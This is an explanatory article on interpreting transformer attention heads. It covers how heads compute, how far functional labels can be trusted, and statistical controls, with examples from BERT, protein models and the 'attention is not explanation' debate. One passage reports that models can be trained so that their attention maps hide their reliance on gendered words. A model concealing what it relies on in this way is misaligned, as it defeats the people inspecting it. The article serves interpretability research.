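# Assigning Functions to Attention Heads, and the Limits of Reading Intent into Attention Weights

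## What an attention head computes and what can be claimed about it

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many models of games, proteins, genes and event records. It copies information between positions in a sequence, and learned weights determine which positions it copies from. Even a modest transformer contains more than a hundred heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, often give a single head a functional label, such as "name mover" or "induction head", for the job it seems to do. Some go further and conclude that the model understands its domain.

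The label given to an attention head may rest on a single plot of its attention weights or on a long series of experiments, and the wording is the same either way. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to understand the short calculation a head performs and have a scale for comparing the claims people make about it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, chess moves or entries in a log. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture and used 512 numbers per token in the base model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, with several heads that run in parallel, and a feed-forward block (also called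 an MLP), which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

Both blocks add to the vectors and leave what was there in place. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. (The equations omit a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) At any depth, then, the running state at a position is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, to which early layers write and from which later layers read. A last matrix turns the final state into a score, or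 logit, for each possible next token.

By the middle of the network, earlier heads may have copied information from other positions into the position of the word "pump". A late head's large attention weight on "pump" therefore does not show that the head is using the word itself, because it may be using the copied information.

### One row of attention, by hand

At each position a head multiplies the running state by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that receives information, and the head compares it with the key of every position that might supply some. The value is what the head copies. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

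Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains one number for every pair of positions, large where query and key match well. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

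For example, a model might be at the last entry of a log that contains an overheating warning, a pump start and a pressure reading, in that order. If the dot products of the query there with the three keys are 16, 8 and 0, and d is 64, as in the original transformer, then dividing by the square root of d, which is 8, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The attention weights are about 0.67 for the warning, 0.24 for the pump start and 0.09 for the pressure reading itself. These three weights are one row of the head's attention pattern, which has a row for every position.

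The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the head distributes its full weight even when no entry is useful.

The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. Real values have dozens of components, but this example uses a single number for each: 0.1 for the warning, 3 for the pump start and 1 for the reading. The sum is 0.07 + 0.73 + 0.09, or about 0.89. The warning has two thirds of the weight but contributes less than a tenth of the result.

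Finally, the output projection, another learned matrix, turns the heads' results into an update of the residual stream. Implementations usually concatenate the results of all heads and multiply once, which hides the separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues show that the matrix splits into one block per head, so the update is the sum of what each head would have written alone. Because the contributions add in this way, it is meaningful to talk about a single head's output.

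### Where a head reads and what it writes

The calculation has two parts. The query and key determine where information comes from, and the value and output projection determine what the head takes from there and writes at the destination. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits, and justify treating them separately with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only transformer, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the complicated behaviour comes from the choice of sources.

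The separation between the reading and writing sides causes some of the errors small models make. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". On the writing side, the source word "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay". The reading side determines only how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently observed errors of this form.

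The label "attends to warnings" describes where a head attends but leaves out how its output affects the model's predictions. Two heads could have identical attention patterns on every log, while one raises the probability of a shutdown and the other lowers it. In a model with more than one layer, a head's output can also enter the queries, keys or values of a later head. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, depend on such a pairing.

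### Which positions a head can see

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Vaswani and colleagues use a causal mask to block this access in the part of their network that generates text. Before the softmax, the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight because e raised to minus infinity is zero. If the model is processing the second log entry and the first two entries score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the third entry has a weight of 0 regardless of its key.

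Other transformers have no such mask. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in hidden words, which made up 15 percent of the tokens in each text, and let every position draw on the text on both sides. In the GPT models of the time, each position could draw only on the text to its left. Anyone who labels a head as predictive has to know which type of model it belongs to. When a model processes a log in both directions, a head can put weight on a breakdown from a position that precedes it. This looks like foresight on a plot, but the breakdown is already part of the model's input.

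### Why attention looked readable

People treated attention weights as reasons for a model's output before transformers existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added an attention step to an English-French translation system built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. They plotted the weights as a grey-scale grid, with English words on one axis and French words on the other. Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal. At "European Economic Area" they correctly ran in the opposite direction, because French puts "zone" first. The paper says that the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

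Attention weights are appealing to interpret because they form an explicit map from token to token, whereas the inner state of a recurrent network is opaque (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). Vaswani and colleagues showed heads that link "making" to "more difficult" and suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes the weights as governing how "important" every other token is for the next representation of the current one. This describes one step inside one layer, but it is easily mistaken for a statement about the model's answer.

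Doubts arose early, even about translation, which had looked like the best case for interpreting attention weights. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared a translation model's attention with the output of a standard word-alignment program. It found that the two could disagree and concluded that attention arguably does not play the role of a word alignment.

Some engineering papers still use the older reading. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) reports that 85.6 percent of a model's attention fell on the vehicle's identity number and 3.9 percent on the description of the repair, and infers that the model "relies primarily on vehicle-specific characteristics". The inference may be right, but the percentages alone don't establish it, because an entry's share of the weight can differ from its share of the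 result, as the three-entry example shows. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction …*, presents attention over the last 30 operating cycles of a jet engine as identifying the cycles that drive each forecast of its remaining life. In that model, which is not a transformer, a recurrent network runs over the window in both directions before the attention step. The state at cycle 20 therefore already contains information from other cycles, so a high weight there does not single out cycle 20.

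### A ladder of claims

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about an attention head on five levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. In an invented example, a transformer predicts the next event in the log of a factory press, and an engineer notices a head in its fifth layer that "attends to warning events". All the numbers for this head are also invented.

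**Correlation.** The head puts 60 percent of its weight on warnings, and more when a fault follows. Whether this is remarkable depends on the base rate. If warnings make up 55 percent of the entries the head can attend to, a head that spread its weight evenly would put 55 percent on them. At best, the engineer can say that the head's weight correlates with warnings in these logs.

The engineer trains a probe, a small classifier, on the head's output, and the probe distinguishes logs that end in a fault from logs that do not. This shows that the information is present in the output, but not that anything later in the network uses it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence, makes this distinction between decodability and use. It also notes that a search for the place where an item in the prompt is easiest to recover tends to end early in the network and close to the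 item, because the model has transformed it least there. The engineer's probe may have detected only that the log contained an overheating warning.

**Intervention effect.** The engineer now removes the head's contribution (an ablation), and the log probability of the correct fault code drops by 0.40 on logs that were not used to choose the head. Removing other heads from the same layer has much less effect. This is the first evidence that the head matters to the output. The drop is an average over many logs, so it could come from a head that matters in half of them and has no effect in the rest. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade such evidence using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. By their standard, the engineer can claim that removing the head changes the prediction under the conditions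 tested, but not that the head is *the* mechanism or that the finding holds for new kinds of input. Huang claims only this kind of effect for five heads in the small language model GPT-2, because the evidence that their effect was specific to one task did not hold up.

**Specific causal contribution.** Removing the head may damage the model in general, so the engineer also measures the effect on predictions of routine events, such as door openings and shift changes. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and control behaviours. If the effect on fault prediction is 0.40 and routine predictions drop by 0.35, specificity is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53, barely above the 0.50 of a head that affects both equally. If routine predictions drop by 0.04, it is 0.91. The survey distinguishes specificity from necessity (how much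 performance is lost when the component is removed) and sufficiency (how much remains when everything else is replaced). A head can be necessary for fault prediction but far from sufficient.

**Mechanistic role.** Here the engineer has to say which property of a warning the head's keys respond to, what the head writes, and which later components use it. The engineer can then make predictions from this account. For example, if the head copies the type of warning forward, transplanting its output from an overheating log into a low-oil log should shift the forecast from an oil fault towards an overheating fault. Huang lists this kind of transplant, called activation patching, among the evidence that the fifth rung would need.

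The rungs rank claims by strength, and success on one does not guarantee success on the next. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that had to add and subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5, while no other type of task lost more than 0.486. Task information was readable from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. However, a transplant test did not support calling it "the head that selects the operation". When Quirke moved the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a control transplant from a prompt that also asked for subtraction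 raised it by 1.338. The head had carried over the general context of the prompt, and nothing in the result was specific to addition.

### Claims that are not on the ladder

More of the same evidence would not establish that "the model understands faults" or that "the head is trying to predict failure." These are additional claims, although they sound like the strongest claims in the same series.

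All five rungs concern one component and its part in one behaviour. Understanding, in any ordinary sense of the word, concerns how the whole model handles a range of situations, such as a press it has no records of or a sensor that raises false alarms. A complete account of the head could even be evidence against understanding. If the engineer established that the head copies the latest warning code and that a later layer looks up the fault that usually follows, the mechanistic claim would be secure, but the model would be doing something that a two-column table can do.

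The word "trying" implies a goal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that intention is hard to define formally because it depends on goals, beliefs and what the system would do in other circumstances, and that the same outward behaviour can come from a genuine internal goal or from a rule of thumb that training happened to reward. They ask for different evidence for claims about behaviour, functional impact and causal mechanisms. In the press example, the goal comes from training, which adjusted the entire network to reduce its prediction errors, and the phrase attributes that objective to one head. The head applies fixed matrices to whatever state arrives, and the engineer's five findings would be the same if it had no aim.

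## Scoring heads against a labelled property

Most functional labels start with a correlation, the weakest kind of evidence for what a head does. A researcher takes an already annotated property, such as which noun is the object of which verb, and measures how much of a head's attention falls where the annotation applies. This takes little compute, because one pass over a few thousand examples yields the attention patterns of every head in the model. Deciding what to compare the score with is harder.

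### The score, worked through on proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which about 20 kinds are common, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. The chain folds, so two amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up close together. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) tested whether attention heads connect such pairs. They counted two amino acids as in contact if the pair was within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. Their main model, TapeBert, has 12 layers of 12 heads and learned from 31 million protein sequences, with no information about shape.

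Let f(i, j) be 1 if the amino acids at positions i and j are in contact and 0 if they are not, and let α(i, j) be the weight that position i gives to position j in the head under study. The score is

p(f) = Σ f(i, j) · 1[α(i, j) > θ] / Σ 1[α(i, j) > θ]

where both sums run over all pairs in all the proteins, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Vig and colleagues set the threshold θ to 0.3. The denominator is then the number of strong weights, and the numerator is the number of those that join a pair in contact.

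If a head had 1,000 weights above 0.3 and 447 of them joined amino acids in contact, its score would be 44.7 percent. TapeBert's best head for contacts, head 12-4 (the fourth head in layer 12), has this score. Only 1.3 percent of all pairs in the data are in contact, so a pair with a weight above 0.3 in this head is about 34 times as likely to be in contact as a random pair. The formula also covers properties of single tokens, with f(i, j) set to 1 whenever position j has the property, whatever i is.

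The threshold strongly affects the result. A row of weights sums to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3, and a head that spreads its weight widely may have none. In the log example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, only the warning would count, although the pump start supplied most of what the head copied. Salesforce, where the study was done, gives a score of 76 percent for the same head, 12-4, at a threshold of 0.9. Both figures are correct, but each is hard to interpret without its threshold.

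The score also doesn't measure how many contacts a head misses. Vig and colleagues included every head with at least 100 strong weights in a sample of up to 5,000 proteins, so a head could qualify with no strong weights in 98 percent of the proteins in a full sample. They excluded attention to delimiter tokens, which often act as attention sinks (positions that receive much weight but contribute little content), so the 44.7 percent is a share of the remaining strong attention.

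In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, that enable the text model Qwen3-8B to predict protein structures. They scored the model's 1,152 heads by AUROC, which needs no threshold. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random pair of amino acids in contact has a higher attention weight than a random pair not in contact, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 24 protein chains held out from training, 39 heads scored above 0.85.

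### One head with three labels

Cells often alter a protein chemically after building it, and databases record the positions of these modifications. Head 11-6 in TapeBert puts 64 percent of its strong attention on modification sites, which is 80 times their base rate of 0.8 percent of positions. Labelling it a "modification head" may be misleading, however, because it also puts 49 percent of its strong attention on binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, against a base rate of 4.8 percent. The two shares total 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of the head's strong attention must fall on positions that have both annotations.

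A third label, "cysteine head", is simpler than either. In an appendix, Vig and colleagues list the head that attends most to each kind of amino acid, and head 11-6 is the top head for cysteine. On a different set of proteins, it puts 83.2 percent of its strong attention on cysteines, against a base rate of 1.3 percent. A head that attended only to cysteines would score well on any annotation that often falls on them. Comparing the head's attention to modified and unmodified cysteines could separate the explanations. If it attends equally to both, the label "modification head" adds nothing to "cysteine head".

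Simple cues of this kind are common. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how the protein model ESM-3 fills in a hidden amino acid when the surrounding segment occurs twice in the chain. Of the 149 heads that mattered consistently for this task, 99 attended mainly at a fixed distance and 43 mainly favoured particular amino acids. The other seven matched positions between the two copies, the pattern one would expect from the task.

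Text models show the same overlap. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) let each BERT head qualify for as many roles as its scores supported. On average across four language tasks, 70.9 percent of the heads that tracked grammatical relations also qualified as "local" heads, which attend to nearby tokens. One head in layer 7 qualified for eight roles.

### Grammar in BERT

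The best-known work of this type concerns English grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* used newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked, for each word, the word it depends on and the type of relation. For instance, an object depends on its verb, and an article on its noun. Without training anything, the researchers took the word with the largest weight as the answer from each of BERT's 144 heads and counted the correct answers for each relation.

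For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed-distance rule, which always picks the word at a set distance, such as the next word or the one two places back. The table shows some of their results.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy of head (%) | Accuracy of fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Article or other determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
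| Verb particle ("give *up*") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Passive auxiliary ("*was* sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Other auxiliary ("*will* sell") | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Adjective | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun before noun ("*stock* market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The highest accuracy in the table, 99.1 percent for verb particles, is only 7.7 points above that of a fixed rule that ignores the words. The result for direct objects is lower but much more informative, because the best fixed rule gets 40 percent. Head 4-10 is the best head for four relations, and for all four the best fixed rule is to choose the next word. The head beats that rule by 0.2 points on nouns before nouns, so "attends to the next word" would describe it just as well there. That description can't explain its 42-point gain on passive auxiliaries.

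No single head could parse whole sentences. The best one found 34.5 percent of all dependencies, against 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. A small classifier trained on the attention weights of all the heads, together with word vectors, reached 77 percent. The same classifier reached 30 percent when most of BERT's parameters were random, and a network that had word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58 percent. Together, the attention patterns therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, but, as with any probe, this doesn't show whether BERT uses it.

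Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, obtained similar results with a larger BERT of 384 heads. Its best head for direct objects scored 86.4 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the positional rule and 12.9 percent for the best head in a network with random weights. For adjectives, the margin over the positional rule was again small, at 84.0 percent against 78.7. They also built complete sentence trees from the weights of single heads. Even when given the correct root word of each sentence, this method produced trees not much better than a chain that links each word to its neighbour. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head for parsing.

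How good a head looks can depend on the baseline. *What Does BERT Look At?* also tested whether heads connect a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. The head it highlighted was correct 65 percent of the time. Always choosing the nearest mention was correct 27 percent of the time, choosing a mention with the same main word 52 percent, and following a short list of hand-written rules 69 percent.

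### Controls that a score needs

The base rate is the easiest baseline to beat. The 1.3 percent for protein contacts is an average over all pairs, including those hundreds of positions apart, and pairs closer in the chain touch more often. A head that attended mostly to moderately close positions could exceed 1.3 percent even if its attention did not depend on the fold. A fairer baseline would be the contact rate among pairs at the distances the head attends to most, which is the protein counterpart of the fixed-distance rule for grammar.

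As a second check, Vig and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each row, so that a row of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0 might become 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. This preserves how concentrated the attention is and which proteins produce strong weights, but breaks the link between weights and particular positions. For cysteine, the top score fell from 83.2 to 9.3 percent, which is still seven times the base rate, presumably because the strong weights occur mostly in proteins rich in cysteine. The head's preference for cysteine is about ninefold when measured against the shuffled score, compared with 64-fold against the base rate.

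TapeBert's top head for another amino acid, glutamine, puts 7.1 percent of its strong attention there, a statistically significant difference from the base rate of 3.8 percent. After shuffling, however, the top head scored 9.2 percent, so in this case the original score is not evidence of a "glutamine head". Shuffling also destroys any preference for a certain distance, so a head that only tracks distance can pass this check. A positional baseline is therefore still necessary.

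**Untrained networks.** Neither a randomly initialised model nor one trained on shuffled protein sequences was useful as a control here, because neither produced any attention weights above 0.3 to score. Lu and colleagues used a better control, running the same network on the same proteins with the adapters switched off. The best head then had an AUROC of 0.67, so the 39 contact heads must come from the training on proteins.

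**Correction for many tests.** If 144 heads had no relation to a property, and a researcher tested each at the usual 5 percent level, about seven would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery would be above 99.9 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. Vig and colleagues applied it, and their main results passed easily. With 20 properties tested on each head, the divisor would be 2,880.

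In a classic 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT, in which parts of the network's activity correlated with whether a film review was positive. A correction removes such false findings, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. Head 11-6 is an example, since chance cannot explain any of its three scores.

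The result of a test also depends on what counts as one observation. Vig and colleagues pooled pairs from all proteins, so a protein with many strong weights counted many times, even though pairs from the same protein are not independent evidence. Pande and colleagues scored each input text separately, dividing the average weight on the target tokens by the average weight on all tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly scores 1. They then tested whether the mean score over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. Some heads averaged above 3 but failed the test because a few extreme texts had inflated the average.

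The highest of 144 head scores is partly due to luck, so a head should be scored on different examples from those used to choose it. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked heads on ten proteins and evaluated them on others. Each head's score was the share of its highest-weighted pairs that were real contacts, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. On a familiar benchmark, the top head of the protein model ESM-2-650M scored 0.678.

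Thorstenson then repeated the procedure with recent proteins that had no close relatives in a large sequence database, so they were unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Only 56 of 553 candidates passed this filter. The top head scored 0.396 on 29 of them. Some of the drop may be because these proteins were harder, but the first score probably overestimated performance on new proteins. Calling one head "the contact head" would also be misleading for this model, because the head that ranked first overall was the best head for fewer than half of the individual proteins.

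### Association and "understanding"

Vig and colleagues call their analyses "purely associative" and say they do not try to establish a causal link between attention and the model's behaviour. Yet the heading above their results is "What does attention understand about proteins?" They suggest that contacts help the model guess hidden amino acids, since amino acids that touch constrain each other. This is plausible, but the score does not test it, and it leaves open the larger question of whether protein models understand any biophysics. The formula contains only attention weights and annotations, so head 12-4 would still score 44.7 percent if the rest of the network made no use of its output.

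## Checking whether attention weights show what a prediction depends on

Anyone who reads attention weights as reasons for a prediction needs evidence that the prediction depends on the inputs with large weights. The best-known tests, from 2019, used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their results apply only partly to transformers.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main models, a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, produces a state for each word. An attention layer averages these states using learned weights, and a final layer makes a prediction from the average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other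 measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when the word is removed. They ranked the words by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation averaged 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

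When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the recurrent layer mixing information between words, as in the jet-engine model described earlier.

For the second question, they kept the trained model and changed only the weights. One negative review had a large weight on "waste", and the model gave it a score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. Very different weights, with the largest on "was", produced the same score. Across the test sets, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The difference they found was often close to the maximum possible. For hospital notes of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did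 change the prediction, probably because a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the attention layer's inputs by importance to the decision, regardless of how earlier layers had transformed those inputs. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that attend to the sentences of a document, neither erasing the top-weighted sentence in this way nor erasing a random one changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of test documents. When only one of the two erasures changed the decision, it was usually the erasure of the top-weighted sentence.

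Serrano and Smith then erased inputs one after another until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, erasing inputs in order of gradient took fewer erasures than erasing them in order of attention weight for more than half of the test documents. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

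### Can the weights vary on their own?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text, and no model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also considered the result unsurprising. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many weightings will give the same answer. They added that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

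Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers. The simplest sets all attention weights equal and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well, the task does not need attention and cannot show whether attention explains anything. On two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 (an accuracy score between 0 and 1) by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets. Their next test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

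In the third test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while making its own attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the effect was smaller than when weights were swapped text by text. On film reviews, the adversary's attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average.

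The last test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores for this test and for the test with equal weights.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
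| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every task, and the adversary's weights were much worse on all but anaemia. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show which words the LSTM itself relied on for a given text, because weights can help a second network without reflecting how the first made its prediction.

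Later work narrowed the disagreement. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, but it failed to produce different weights. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. They also separated two standards that people had mixed up in the debate. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

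### From recurrent networks to transformers

The classifiers in this debate produce one row of attention weights per text. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 40 layers of 40 heads produces 160,000 rows for an input of 100 tokens. No single row can represent how such a model uses its input.

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason not to apply the swapping result directly to all models. In a recurrent classifier that reads one text, attention works much like a set of gates, and changing the weights does little harm. In translation models and networks built on self-attention, such as transformers, changing the learned weights significantly degrades performance. These models depend more on their attention weights as a whole, but that does not show that each individual weight measures importance.

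The problem of mixed information carries over and grows with depth. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a weight describes only one step of the computation. Models can also be trained to produce misleading weights. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used these words, but their attention maps no longer showed it.

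Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention directly in language models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, which raised the weight on these tokens by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters did not improve significantly, and OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but lost about as much elsewhere. A larger Llama model got worse, though in only two runs. The evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away and changed all heads at once. Still, the results show that increasing attention to a class of useful tokens does not necessarily improve predictions.

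### Weight and contribution

In the earlier log example, the warning had the largest weight but contributed least. Suppose a full unit of weight would add 0.1 to the logit for a shutdown if it were on the warning, 0.4 if it were on the pump start, and 5 if it were on the pressure reading.

| Entry | Weight | Contribution per unit of weight | Contribution | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
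| Warning | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 11 |
| Pump start | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.096 | 16 |
| Pressure reading | 0.09 | 5 | 0.450 | 73 |

Ranking the entries by contribution reverses their ranking by weight. If 0.05 of the weight moved from the reading to the warning, the plot would look almost the same, but the head's contribution would drop by 0.245, or 40 percent. But if two entries had identical values, any amount of weight could move between them without changing the output.

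Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, developed a measure that includes both factors. They write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᵒ

Norm-based analysis ranks the inputs by ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the vector that each one adds. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that position j would add if it had all the weight. The function f combines the value step, including its constant term bᵛ, with the output projection.

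In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, so the fiftyfold difference in the example is extreme. But in one head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Weight and contribution differed most for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This token receives much attention, but its higher weights tended to go with shorter f(x) vectors (a correlation of −0.69), so the two effects largely cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

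Researchers had found that attention in translation models matched word alignments poorly, but much of the apparent failure came from matching the weights to the wrong word. When Kobayashi and colleagues tested a German-English transformer, the best layer's weights gave an alignment error of 47.7 percent when matched to the word the model was about to produce, but 29.8 percent when matched to the word it had just produced. Using norms lowered the error further, to 25.0 percent.

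A norm still doesn't measure direction, so two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can be irrelevant to the answer. The table above avoids this problem by assuming a known effect on one logit. In a real network, that effect depends on every later layer.

One can test whether low attention weights go with low importance in a given model. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for forecasting irregular time series, reports that removing the three least attended variables caused almost no change in the error. This rules out a reversal as drastic as the one in the example, at least on average. It doesn't establish that the weights rank the more heavily attended variables correctly.

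### Attention sinks

The separator token is an attention sink in BERT, as the first token usually is in language models that generate text. The common explanation is that each row of weights must sum to 1, even when no input is useful. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the spare weight going to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. *What Does BERT Look At?* had suggested that attention to the separator token acts as this kind of "no-op", and the small norms that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support it.

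Sinks can distort unrelated measurements. When Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance, the weight jumped at exactly 100 tokens, in one Llama model to more than three times its level at five tokens. Their sampling had included the first token at that distance. They excluded the result, but an average over many distances could have hidden the jump. In an event log, where the first entry is often the same (such as "case opened"), a sink could easily lead someone to label a head "attends to the opening of the case".

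Recent work looks for what produces a sink inside the network. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the sink appears suddenly around layer 2, the same layer where the first token's hidden-state vector becomes much longer. Sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so the first token's meaning cannot be the cause. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) adds an intervention to this correlational evidence. It found that the geometry of the hidden states changes two or three layers before the sink appears. Editing that geometry altered the sinks in later layers but not attention in the edited layer.

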